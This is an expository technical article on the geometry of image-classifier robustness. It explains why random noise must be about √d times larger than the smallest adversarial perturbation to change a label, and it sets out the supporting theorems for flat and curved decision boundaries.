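# How well image classifiers tolerate random noise: high-dimensional theory and the evidence from deep networks

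## Image classifiers, decision boundaries and kinds of noise

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, for example "whale" or "turtle". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic. Camera sensors add random noise to pictures, and a person who wants the classifier to fail can alter a picture deliberately. A change computed from the classifier itself can switch the label while being too faint for a person to notice. Random noise usually has to be much larger to change the label, often hundreds of times larger for photographs.

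### Images and decision boundaries

A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high holds three numbers for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers. This count is the input dimension, d. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The picture is then a point in the d-dimensional cube [0,1]^d, and a perturbation is a list of d numbers added to it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this convention. Three image datasets recur in the literature: MNIST (handwritten digits, d = 784), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, d = 3,072) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, which many networks take at 224 × 224 pixels).

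For each class k, a classifier computes a score f_k(x) from the image x, and it returns the class with the highest score. In an affine classifier, often called linear, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k

Here w_k is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding up the results. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal, so (w_i − w_j) · x + (b_i − b_j) = 0. This equation describes a straight line for d = 2, a plane for d = 3, and in higher dimensions a hyperplane, which is also flat and has d − 1 dimensions.

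A deep network's scores are not weighted sums of the pixels, so its decision boundaries can curve, though they may be nearly flat close to a given image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares networks with the half-space model, an idealised case in which all the misclassified inputs near an image lie beyond a single flat boundary.

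### The adversarial distance

The adversarial distance, r*, is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer on a given image. Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squares of the d changes. Geometrically, r* is the distance from the image to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

For an affine classifier a formula gives r* exactly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it out. With two classes and a single score f(x) = w · x + b whose sign decides the label, the shortest way to the boundary is the perpendicular, and

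r* = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With more classes, the same calculation applies to the boundary between the current class and each rival. The score gap divided by the length of w_k − w_i gives the distance to rival k, and r* is the smallest of these distances.

A classifier can be accurate on typical images and still have a small r*. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an artificial example. Each square image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount *a* in the vertical images and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones. An affine classifier that adds up the pixels and ignores the line gets every image right. Shifting every pixel by *a* removes the only cue it uses, so its adversarial distance is √d · *a*, which shrinks to zero as *a* does.

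Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers have to search for r*. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with its best affine approximation at the current point, steps to the flat boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The procedure is greedy, so it is not guaranteed to end at the nearest boundary point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that every attack of this kind returns an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

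The size of the perturbation found can depend heavily on the search method. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool found perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's length, against 4.7% for a quick one-step method. Part of that gap arises because the one-step method limits the largest change to any single value and does not try to minimise Euclidean length. In noise studies, if a search overestimates r*, the ratio of random noise to r* comes out too low.

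### Worst-case, random and semi-random noise

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) distinguish kinds of noise by the choice of a subspace S, the set of directions in which the perturbation may vary. For a given S, they look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. The dimension of S, written m, is the number of independent directions it contains.

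- **Worst-case noise:** S is the whole space, so m = d. The search may combine all directions freely, and the length it finds is r* itself.
- **Random noise:** S is a single line through the image, so m = 1. Chance picks the direction of the line, with every direction equally likely, and one moves along it, forwards or backwards, until the label changes.
- **Semi-random noise:** chance picks m directions, and the search then looks for the shortest label-changing combination of them.

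In semi-random noise, only the subspace is random. Someone who can query or inspect the classifier still searches that subspace for the worst perturbation available. With m = 10, ten directions are drawn at random from a 150,528-dimensional space, and the search determines how much of each to use. Ordinary camera noise involves no such search. A perturbation picked at random inside a randomly chosen subspace would be a random direction in the full space, so any advantage that semi-random noise has over random noise comes from the search.

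For flat boundaries, the theory predicts that random noise must be about √d times as long as r* to change the answer, and semi-random noise about √(d/m) times as long. The noise ratio is the measured value of these factors, found by dividing the length of random or semi-random noise needed to change the answer by r*. In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, random noise, semi-random noise with m = 10 and a worst-case perturbation all make the network VGG-F label a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke", but their lengths are very different.

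Studies also define "the noise needed" differently for random noise. Moving along a random line until the label changes gives one length per direction. The 2015 analysis of linear classifiers instead uses the largest radius a sphere around the image can have before more than a chosen fraction of the points on it receive a different label. Ford and colleagues add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel value and find the standard deviation at which 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified. A 1% criterion requires less noise than a 50% criterion, so the resulting ratios differ by a constant factor even when they all grow with √d. Comparing numbers from different studies therefore requires checking which criterion each study used.

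### Length and per-pixel size

A perturbation's length alone is a poor measure of how strongly it alters a picture, because the length combines the changes to all d values. The per-pixel size corrects for this by dividing the length by √d, which gives the root-mean-square change per value. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

A perturbation of length 0.2 has a per-pixel size of 0.2 / 388, or about 0.0005, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the average change is roughly an eighth of that. If every value moved by the average amount, saving the picture in 8 bits would erase the perturbation, but a perturbation concentrated in fewer pixels could survive.

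Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every value has a per-pixel size of 0.1. Its length is about 0.1 × 388, or 39, nearly 200 times the length of the first perturbation.

The length of such noise stays within a fraction of a per cent of 39 from one draw to the next. Its square is a sum of 150,528 independent terms, and in a sum that long, terms above and below the average nearly cancel out. Almost all noisy copies of an image therefore lie close to the surface of one sphere around it, which is why Gaussian noise and a random point on a sphere are nearly interchangeable in high dimensions.

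Noise with the same standard deviation on each value moves a point farther in a space with more dimensions. Ford and colleagues note that, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical sample lies about 0.17 from its starting point in three dimensions and about 5.54 away in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Scionis and colleagues include this limit in their definition of the smallest perturbation, but the 2016 scheme of worst-case, random and semi-random noise does not. The difference is usually slight for a perturbation of length 0.2. Strong Gaussian noise, however, pushes many dark and bright values out of range, and clipping them back reduces the noise's length somewhat.

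### The origin of the puzzle

The subject began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They found one for every image they tried. One of their handwritten-digit networks misclassified 2% of unaltered test images. Changes computed for that network, with an average per-pixel size of 0.062, raised the error rate to 100%, while Gaussian noise of almost the same size, 0.06, raised it only to 2.2%.

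When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the computed changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel value over 64 images, which is less than two brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified inputs form "pockets" of very low probability, which lie near almost every image but which random sampling practically never hits. That would explain the contrast with random noise, but it would also mean that the classifier's regions have an extremely intricate shape.

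Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like affine classifiers. If every pixel value changes by the same small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all d contributions to the weighted sum have the same sign. The score then rises by ε times d times the average size of a weight, which is large when there are enough pixel values, even if ε is small. For random noise with zero mean, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and the expected change in the score is zero.

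They supported this account with an attack that relies on it, the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as affine around the image and takes one step of the kind just described. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the digits. They also followed the attack direction outwards from an image and found that the wrong labels filled long, unbroken stretches, which fits a broad region beyond a boundary much better than scattered pockets. But a successful step shows only that the affine approximation is good enough in the attack direction and over the length of that step. Random noise goes in other directions and often much farther, where the boundary might have bent.

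The calculation also gives only the expected change, which is zero, and not the typical size of the change, which is needed to determine how much random noise a classifier withstands. The 2015 analysis of linear classifiers supplied this missing quantity, the factor √d, explicitly to explain what Szegedy and colleagues had seen.

This does not explain why r* is so small. Salvatore and colleagues list several competing explanations, including local linearity, reliance on predictive but fragile features, and the geometry of high-dimensional space. They describe adversarial examples as still unsolved after more than a decade. The √d relation predicts noise tolerance from a given r*, so it can hold whichever explanation is right.

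### Relative and absolute tolerance

Noise tolerance relative to r*, the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer, is easy to confuse with accuracy on noisy images. A classifier can withstand random noise much larger than r* and still label noisy images inaccurately.

If random noise must have a length of about √d · r* to change the label, then its typical size on each value is that length divided by √d, or about r*. An image with r* = 0.2 should therefore keep its label until the noise on each value approaches 0.2, which is heavy noise. With r* = 0.02, the limit falls to about 0.02, or five steps of an 8-bit file. The noise ratio is about 388 in both cases.

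The task with the vertical and horizontal lines is an extreme example of this. If the images have 100 × 100 pixels, so that √d = 100, and the brightness shift a is 0.0001, then r* is 0.01. The classifier makes no errors on clean images and its boundary is perfectly flat, but Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces its accuracy to about 54%, barely better than chance.

Real networks also differ widely in the absolute amount of noise they tolerate. Ford and colleagues call image classifiers "distinctly subhuman" on pictures with Gaussian noise. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 trained models on ImageNet pictures with strong noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 0.44 of the full pixel range. Two of the models were vision transformers, a common type of network, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. With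 noise, the accuracy of the first fell from 79.15% to 62.21%, and that of the second from 78.42% to 30.50%. The second takes larger pictures, 384 pixels on a side, so its √d is about 665, compared with 388 for the first. It therefore has the larger predicted noise ratio, yet it did far worse on the noisy pictures, although the two models also differ in size and training.

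## The proof for classifiers with flat boundaries

For an affine classifier, the amount of random noise needed to change the answer depends only on the adversarial distance r* and the angle between the noise and the shortest path to the boundary. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to that path, so only about 1/√d of the noise's length moves the image towards or away from the boundary.

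### The distance along a random line

Take an affine classifier with two classes. The shortest path from the image to the boundary is the perpendicular, of length r*.

Let v be any other direction, expressed as a vector of length 1, and let θ be the angle between v and the shortest path. Moving a distance t along v carries the image a distance t cos θ towards the boundary, so the image arrives there when t cos θ = r*. If cos θ is negative, v leads away from the boundary, but the same line meets the boundary on the other side of the image. A search in both directions therefore finds the boundary at the distance

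t = r* / |cos θ|

At an angle of 60° this distance is 2r*, and at 89° it is about 57r*.

We now need the typical size of cos θ when v is random. We can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first one points along the shortest path. This doesn't change the distribution of v, because v is equally likely to point in any direction. Since v has length 1, cos θ is its first coordinate, and the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. The coordinates all have the same distribution, so the average of each square is exactly 1/d, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, 1/√d is 0.0026, which corresponds to an angle of 89.85°.

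The full distribution follows from a standard way of drawing random directions. Draw d independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then divide the whole list by its length. When d is large, that length is very close to √d. So cos θ behaves like Z/√d, where Z is a single standard Gaussian number, and

t ≈ √d · r* / |Z|

Half of the time |Z| is below 0.674, so the median distance is √d · r* / 0.674, or about 1.48√d · r*. For a 224 × 224 colour image, this is about 575 times the adversarial distance.

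The distance to the boundary along a random line varies widely around the median. Five percent of lines meet the boundary within 0.51√d · r*, and another five percent meet it only beyond 16√d · r*. The average distance is infinite, because lines almost parallel to the boundary meet it very far away and are common enough to dominate the average. The median is therefore the better summary for a two-class affine classifier.

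Ordinary noise moves an image in one direction only, without a search forwards and backwards. Noise of length √d · r* changes the answer if Z is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Other lengths follow in the same way from the Gaussian distribution:

| Length of the noise | Answer changes in one random direction | Answer changes in at least one of two opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
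| 0.25√d · r* | 0.003% | 0.006% |
| 0.43√d · r* | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5√d · r* | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| √d · r* | 16% | 32% |
| 1.48√d · r* | 25% | 50% |
| 2√d · r* | 31% | 62% |
| 10√d · r* | 46% | 92% |

The failure rate rises gradually with the size of the noise, with no sharp threshold at √d · r*. With two classes, it never exceeds 50% when each random direction is searched only one way, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary. A study that sets its threshold at a 1% error rate should find a noise ratio of 0.43√d, while one that searches each direction both ways and takes the median should find 1.48√d.

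### Bounds with explicit constants

The Gaussian formula is an approximation for large d. Fawzi and colleagues proved a version with explicit bounds in their 2015 analysis of linear classifiers. For two classes and any μ below 1/12, the largest sphere around an image on which at most a share μ of the points change label has a radius between

√d · r* / √(2 ln(2/μ)) and √d · r* / √(1 − 12μ)

At μ = 1%, the bounds are 0.31√d · r* and 1.07√d · r*, and the Gaussian value, 0.43√d · r*, lies between them. So the proof gives the correct growth with d and determines the constant to within a factor of about 3.5.

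The allowance for a few errors is essential. If μ is zero, the largest permissible sphere has radius r*, because any larger sphere has a cap beyond the boundary. In high dimensions, that cap is a tiny share of the sphere's surface, but still more than zero.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with their images of vertical and horizontal lines. They made the brightness cue fainter as the images grew, which kept r* at 0.1 for every image size, but the noise tolerance still rose with d. At d = 2,500 and μ = 1%, the theorem implies a tolerance of at least 15 times r*, and a sharper form of the upper bound limits it to 34 times r*. The Gaussian formula gives about 21 times r*.

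They also trained an affine classifier on real data, using a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten fours from fives. With every image scaled to length 1, the average adversarial distance was 0.08 and the average tolerance for random noise at μ = 1% was 0.97, a ratio of about 12. For MNIST √d is 28, so the formula gives 0.43 × 28, which is also about 12. Because 0.08 is rounded, the measured ratio could be anywhere between 11.4 and 13, but the agreement is close for a formula with no adjustable constant.

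The theorem that later work usually cites comes from the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, which extends the result to any number of classes, L. (It also covers searches within m random directions, with √(d/m) in place of √d.) For a search both ways along one random line, the distance t to a change of label satisfies

√ζ₁ · √d · r* ≤ t ≤ √ζ₂ · √d · r*

with a probability of at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. The reader of the theorem may choose δ, and a smaller δ buys a higher probability at the price of a wider range. The constants are

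ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

ζ₂ = e / δ²

where the second formula is the form that applies for small δ.

The proof starts with |cos θ|, which for each rival class is the fraction of the length of the weight difference w_k − w_i that remains after projection onto the random line. Its distribution would be the same if the line were fixed and the vector's direction were random, so a standard bound on the coordinates of random points on a sphere applies. This bound implies that the probability that |cos θ| is unusually large is at most δ, and so is the probability that it is unusually small.

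When there are several rivals, the proof of the upper limit uses only the nearest one, because the label must have changed by the time the line crosses that rival's boundary. The lower limit requires that no rival's boundary comes too close, so the proof adds up the failure probabilities for all the rivals.

With δ = 0.05, the constants allow t to lie between 0.31 and 33 times √d · r*. For two classes, the theorem guarantees that t falls in this range with a probability of at least 70%. The Gaussian formula gives a true probability of about 97%, so the guarantee is correct but loose.

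With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 1 − 2(L + 1)δ is negative at δ = 0.05, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The expression is positive only when δ is below about 0.0005. At δ = 0.0001, the probability is 0.8 and the lower limit is 0.198√d · r*, or about 77r* for a 224 × 224 colour image, but the upper limit grows to more than six million times r*. For an image with r* = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.3 million, while the opposite corners of the cube of possible images are 388 apart.

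The claim that classifiers tolerate random noise depends only on the lower limit, so the useless upper limit does not weaken it. The steps of the proof show that the lower limit fails with probability at most δ for each class, so it holds on its own with probability at least 1 − Lδ, which is 0.9 in this example. An image with r* = 0.2 then keeps its label along at least 90% of random lines until the noise reaches a length of about 15, which is 0.04 per pixel, or ten brightness levels in an 8-bit file.

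Even this guarantee is pessimistic. Applying the Gaussian formula to each class and adding the failure probabilities in the same way raises it from 77r* to 100r*. Both calculations also assume that every rival's boundary is as close as the nearest one. If ten rivals had boundaries that close, all at right angles to one another, the median distance would fall from 1.48√d · r* to 0.55√d · r*. With 999 such rivals it would be about 0.3√d · r*, still more than 100 times the adversarial distance. Extra classes reduce the constant slowly because the Gaussian distribution has thin tails, which make the largest of many draws only a few times larger than a typical draw.

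### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry works in reverse, and an error rate measured on noisy images then gives the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues use it in this form. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. However many values there are, the component of this noise along the shortest path to the boundary is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes an error when that component exceeds r*. If μ is the share of noisy copies that it gets wrong, then

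μ = Φ(−r*/σ), and so r* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula is exact for a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. It assumes that the noise doesn't change the image's correct label.

In their worked example, a classifier makes 1% errors in noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10 such noise typically has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance, and for a 224 × 224 colour image the ratio is 167. In three dimensions the noise would typically be shorter than the distance to the nearest error. The ratio changes because the noise gets longer as d grows, while the error rate and r* stay the same.

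On this account, we should expect a classifier that makes occasional errors in noise to have a small adversarial distance. The distance also grows very slowly as those errors become rarer. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises r* only from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that an adversarial distance above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ even in very strong noise with σ = 0.6, which is too low to measure by sampling noisy images.

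A related theorem does not assume a flat boundary, but it concerns the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy image, whereas the formula above measures from the clean image. Suppose Gaussian noise hits a set of errors with probability μ, where μ is below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, the median distance from a noisy image to that set is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the set's shape. The distance reaches this maximum when the errors fill a half-space, so no boundary with the same error rate in noise gives a larger median distance than a flat one. Just as the circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane figures with a given area, the half-space has the fewest noisy images close to it of all error sets with a given probability.

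### Measures of size other than Euclidean length

The factor √d depends on measuring both kinds of perturbation by Euclidean length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) analysed other measures in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. The ℓp norm of a perturbation r is ‖r‖_p = (Σ|r_i|^p)^(1/p), where r_i is the change to the i-th coordinate of the input. This is Euclidean length when p = 2, the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1, and the largest absolute change in the limit p = ∞.

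The random noise is a point drawn uniformly from the set of perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most some radius. For p = ∞, this is independent uniform noise on every pixel value, a common model of the rounding errors that arise when a file stores few brightness levels. For p = 1, most values barely change and a few change a lot, as in the "salt and pepper" noise of a faulty sensor.

Two calculations lead to the result. The smallest worst-case change, measured in the ℓp norm, is |f(x)| / ‖w‖_p′, where p′ is the number for which 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. Random noise of radius 1 changes the score by a typical amount of about ‖w‖₂ / d^(1/p), because its many positive and negative contributions largely cancel. To change the answer, random noise therefore needs a radius of about d^(1/p) · |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. Dividing by the worst-case size gives the noise ratio in the ℓp norm, up to a constant factor:

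d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂

The constants in the theorem depend on the error rate μ that counts as failure, but not on d, the image or the weights. The theorem gives no numerical values for them, so it establishes how the ratio grows but not its exact size. For independent Gaussian noise, Franceschi and colleagues give explicit constants. With μ = 1%, the limits are 0.33√d and 1.10√d, almost the same as in the 2015 theorem.

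For p = 2 the two norms of w cancel, which leaves √d for every affine classifier. For other values of p, the ratio depends on how the classifier spreads its weights over the pixels:

| Norm | One pixel value has all the weight | All weights have the same size | Weights point in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (total change) | d | √d | about √(2d ln d) |
| p = 2 (Euclidean length) | √d | √d | √d |
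| p = ∞ (largest change) | 1 | √d | about 0.8√d |

The entry 1 marks the case in which random noise is practically as effective as the worst-case change, when both are measured by the largest change to any pixel value. Suppose that a classifier reads a single pixel value and ignores the others. An attacker has to change that value by some amount r to change the answer. Uniform noise that shifts every value by up to 1.02r in either direction changes the answer in 1% of cases, however many pixels the image has.

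Measured in Euclidean length, the ratio for the same classifier is still the full √d. The attacker puts the whole perturbation into one pixel value, while random noise spreads its length over d values, of which d − 1 have no effect. Because the Euclidean ratio compares total lengths, it can be large even when the noise changes each pixel value no more than the attack changes the one value it targets.

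Classifiers between the two extremes have intermediate ratios. If k pixel values carry equal weight and the rest carry none, the ratio for p = ∞ is of order √k. A classifier that weights 10,000 of the 150,528 values equally and ignores the rest would have a ratio of about 100, compared with 388 if it used them all. Franceschi and colleagues also proved that, if the direction of w is random, the ratio is of order √d for every p greater than 1. There is no obvious reason for an image classifier to rely on only a few pixels, so √d is a reasonable expectation, but it depends on this assumption about the weights and doesn't follow from flatness alone.

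The researchers tested the assumption on a trained affine classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of values of p, they searched for the smallest radius at which 1.5% of noisy copies changed label. After they fitted one constant, the formula for random weights matched the measurements closely across all the norms. The trained weights were evidently far from the one-pixel extreme.

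### Noise of a fixed length

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, state the contrast between random and worst-case noise as a probability. They draw a perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, where R is at least r*. If the boundary is flat, the probability that the perturbation changes the answer is at most

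½ (1 − r*²/R²)^(d/2)

For noise ten times as long as the adversarial distance, this is about one in ten million on CIFAR-10 and less than 10⁻³²⁸ for a 224 × 224 colour image. Sutton and colleagues conclude that finding adversarial weaknesses by sampling random noise may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

The exponentially small probability is consistent with the 16% for noise of length √d · r*, because R scales differently with d in the two cases. If R is a fixed multiple of r*, the probability of an error falls exponentially as d grows. If R = √d · r*, the fraction r*²/R² = 1/d shrinks fast enough to offset the growing power d/2, and the bound approaches ½e^(−1/2), or about 30%. The exact probability of 16% is below this upper bound.

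So far the image has been fixed. To find out how often such images occur, Sutton and colleagues add a model of the data. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at a distance h from it. The points need not be spread evenly within a ball, but their density is never more than A times that of an even spread. In high dimension, the classifier is accurate even when h is small and the balls overlap almost completely, because nearly all the volume of a ball lies within a few multiples of 1/√d of the flat slice through its centre parallel to the boundary. Most points of each class are therefore on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance close to h.

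They prove three bounds for this model:

- The classifier mislabels a share of at most ½A(1 − h²)^(d/2) of the points.
- The share of points that no perturbation of length s can push across the boundary is at most ½A(1 − (s − h)²)^(d/2), for s between h and 1 + h.
- Random noise from a ball of radius R causes an error with a probability of at most A(1 − h²/(1 + R)²)^(d/2).

With evenly spread points (A = 1), h = 0.05 and d = 10,000, the classifier mislabels fewer than two points in a million. All but about two in a million have a successful attack of length 0.1. Random noise with R = 0.5, five times as long as that attack, causes errors less than 0.4% of the time. This very simple model therefore combines high accuracy, small adversarial distances and tolerance of much larger random noise, without an irregular boundary or a defect in training.

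The third bound is loose for strong noise. At R = 2.5, which is fifty times h, it allows an error rate of 36%, while the Gaussian approximation gives about 3%. An error rate of 3% is no longer negligible, which is consistent with the √d relation because R is then half of √d · h.

Attacks are easy in this model because the gradient of the classifier's loss (the direction in which its error measure rises fastest) points exactly along the shortest path to the boundary. That path has the same direction for every image of a class, so one perturbation can work on many images. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a perturbation moves one point a fixed distance past the boundary, the probability that it also works on another point of the same class approaches 1 as d grows. With d = 10,000 and a distance of 0.1, that probability exceeds 0.9999.

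The guarantee against random noise assumes that the noise's length stays fixed as the number of pixels grows. Sutton and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails for noise with a fixed size on each pixel value, whose length grows as √d. Camera noise behaves this way if each pixel value has the same noise level at any resolution. Under Ford and colleagues' formula, the error rate then depends only on r*/σ, so a higher dimension gives no protection unless r* rises with it.

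The guarantee also assumes that the distance from typical images to the boundary doesn't shrink as d grows. Sutton and colleagues built a counterexample by cutting a ball of radius 1 in half and giving one half to each class. A flat boundary along the cut classifies every point correctly, but most points lie within a distance of order 1/√d of the cut, and no gap separates the classes. They proved that random noise of a fixed length R then causes errors at a rate that stays above a positive constant however large d becomes. The Gaussian approximation gives this rate as arctan(R)/π, which is 25% for noise as long as the ball's radius and 3% for noise a tenth as long.

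If the two half-balls are a fixed distance apart, the error rate again falls exponentially with d. Sutton and colleagues therefore attribute the contrast between random and adversarial noise to the margin between typical images and the boundary. Without that margin, in their account, the contrast disappears because a modest number of random samples is enough to show how close the boundary is.

But the boundary between the half-balls is flat, so for each image the median distance along a random line is still 1.48√d · r*. At d = 10,000, a typical r* is 0.0067, and random noise must have a length of about 1, roughly 150 times r*, to change the answer. At d = 1,000,000, the typical r* is ten times smaller and the ratio is ten times larger, so the necessary noise length is still about 1. In this example, the ratio grows entirely because the adversarial distance r* shrinks.

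## When the decision boundary is curved

Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so the proof for flat boundaries doesn't apply to them directly. The √d relation still holds if the boundary stays close to its tangent plane, the flat surface that touches it at the point nearest the image. It has to stay close out to the distance that random noise moves the image.

A random line typically reaches the tangent plane after about √d · r*, which is much longer than r*, and almost all of this movement is parallel to the plane. At a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). With s = √d · r*, the departure is d · r*²/(2R), which equals r* when R = d · r*/2. For a 224 × 224 colour image with r* = 0.2, this radius is about 15,000, while opposite corners of the cube of possible images are only 388 apart. A spherical boundary with a radius of a few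 thousand would be almost flat near the image but still change the noise ratio a great deal.

### A theorem for smooth boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues (2016) measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes by fitting balls against it. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely in one class's region. They do the same for the other class and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit on both sides, and a spherical boundary of radius R has κ = 1/R.

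This definition also gives narrow regions a high curvature, even when their boundaries are flat. If one class occupies a slab of thickness w between two flat parallel sheets, the largest ball that fits inside it has radius w/2, so κ = 2/w.

Let r_k be the distance from the image to the boundary with a rival class k, and let t_k be the length of the shortest perturbation within m random directions that crosses this boundary. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ are those of the theorem for flat boundaries. They depend on m and on δ, which sets the failure probability, and for large m both are close to 1. Define

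c = κ · r_k · ζ₂ · d/m

Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper states that if c is at most 0.2, then with a probability of at least 1 − 4δ

(1 − 0.625c) · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ t_k / r_k ≤ (1 + 2.25c) · √ζ₂ · √(d/m)

With c = 0 this is the flat result again.

The proof uses the two balls of radius 1/κ that touch the boundary at the point nearest the image. The near ball lies in the image's own region and the far ball in the rival's, so the line must cross the boundary between leaving the near ball and entering the far one. In the plane that contains the shortest path and the line, the balls become circles, and elementary geometry gives the distances along the line to these two points. They differ from the distance to the tangent plane by a fraction of at most 0.625 and 2.25 times κ · r_k · tan²θ, respectively, where θ is the angle between the line and the shortest path. Since tan²θ is about d/m for a random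 subspace, the permissible curvature shrinks in proportion to m/d.

Corollary 1 extends the theorem to many classes. If every nearby rival satisfies c ≤ 0.2, then

0.875 · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r* ≤ t ≤ 1.45 · √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r*

with a probability of at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ, where L is the number of classes and t is the length at which the label changes to any other class. The numbers 0.875 and 1.45 are the two brackets of Theorem 2 evaluated at c = 0.2. The corollary ignores any rival whose boundary lies farther away than the upper limit, because the label will already have changed by then. Without this exclusion, a class that shares no boundary with the image's class would have an infinite r_k and could never meet the condition.

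The condition applies to each pair of classes separately. The edge of the image's region has a corner where the boundaries with two other classes meet. No ball inside the region can touch the tip of that corner, so the curvature measured on the whole edge would be infinite there. This happens even in an affine classifier with three classes, for which the √d relation holds. Each pairwise boundary continues smoothly past the corner, so its own κ can be small or zero.

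### Whether deep networks meet the condition

For purely random noise (m = 1) and δ = 0.05, ζ₂ is about 1,087. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the condition then requires κ · r_k < 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. If r_k is 0.2, a ball with a radius of more than 160 million must fit on each side of the boundary at every boundary point, including points far outside the cube of possible images.

With 1,000 classes, even this isn't enough, because the probability, 1 − 4(L + 2)δ, is negative at δ = 0.05. Lowering δ to 0.0001 raises the probability to 60% but tightens the curvature limit to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

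The condition is far easier to meet when the search covers more directions. At m = 0.001d, or about 151 directions, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for δ = 0.05 and still 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for δ = 0.0001. Fawzi and colleagues report that one of their classifiers satisfied the condition at about this m. They used the boundary's curvature in a two-dimensional slice instead of estimating κ, which they call difficult to approximate in high dimensions. They acknowledge that the slice curvature is not the quantity in the theorem. A slice in a random direction can easily miss the most sharply curved part of a boundary.

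Many networks also fail the condition because their units apply a piecewise linear function, so their boundaries consist of flat facets joined at creases. On one side of a crease, no ball can touch it without crossing the boundary, so κ is infinite. The theorem therefore does not by itself establish the √d relation between purely random noise and r* for deep networks.

Its limit is much stricter than the conclusion needs, however. The large value of ζ₂ at m = 1 comes from the few random lines that run almost parallel to the tangent plane. The two-ball geometry gives less extreme figures for a line at a typical angle, with cos θ = 1/√d. For two classes and a 224 × 224 colour image they are:

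| κ · r* | The label cannot change before | The label must have changed by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 388 r* | 388 r* |
| 10⁻⁶ | 362 r* | 423 r* |
| 10⁻⁵ | 258 r* | no limit |
| 10⁻⁴ | 118 r* | no limit |
| 10⁻³ | 42 r* | no limit |
| 10⁻² | 14 r* | no limit |

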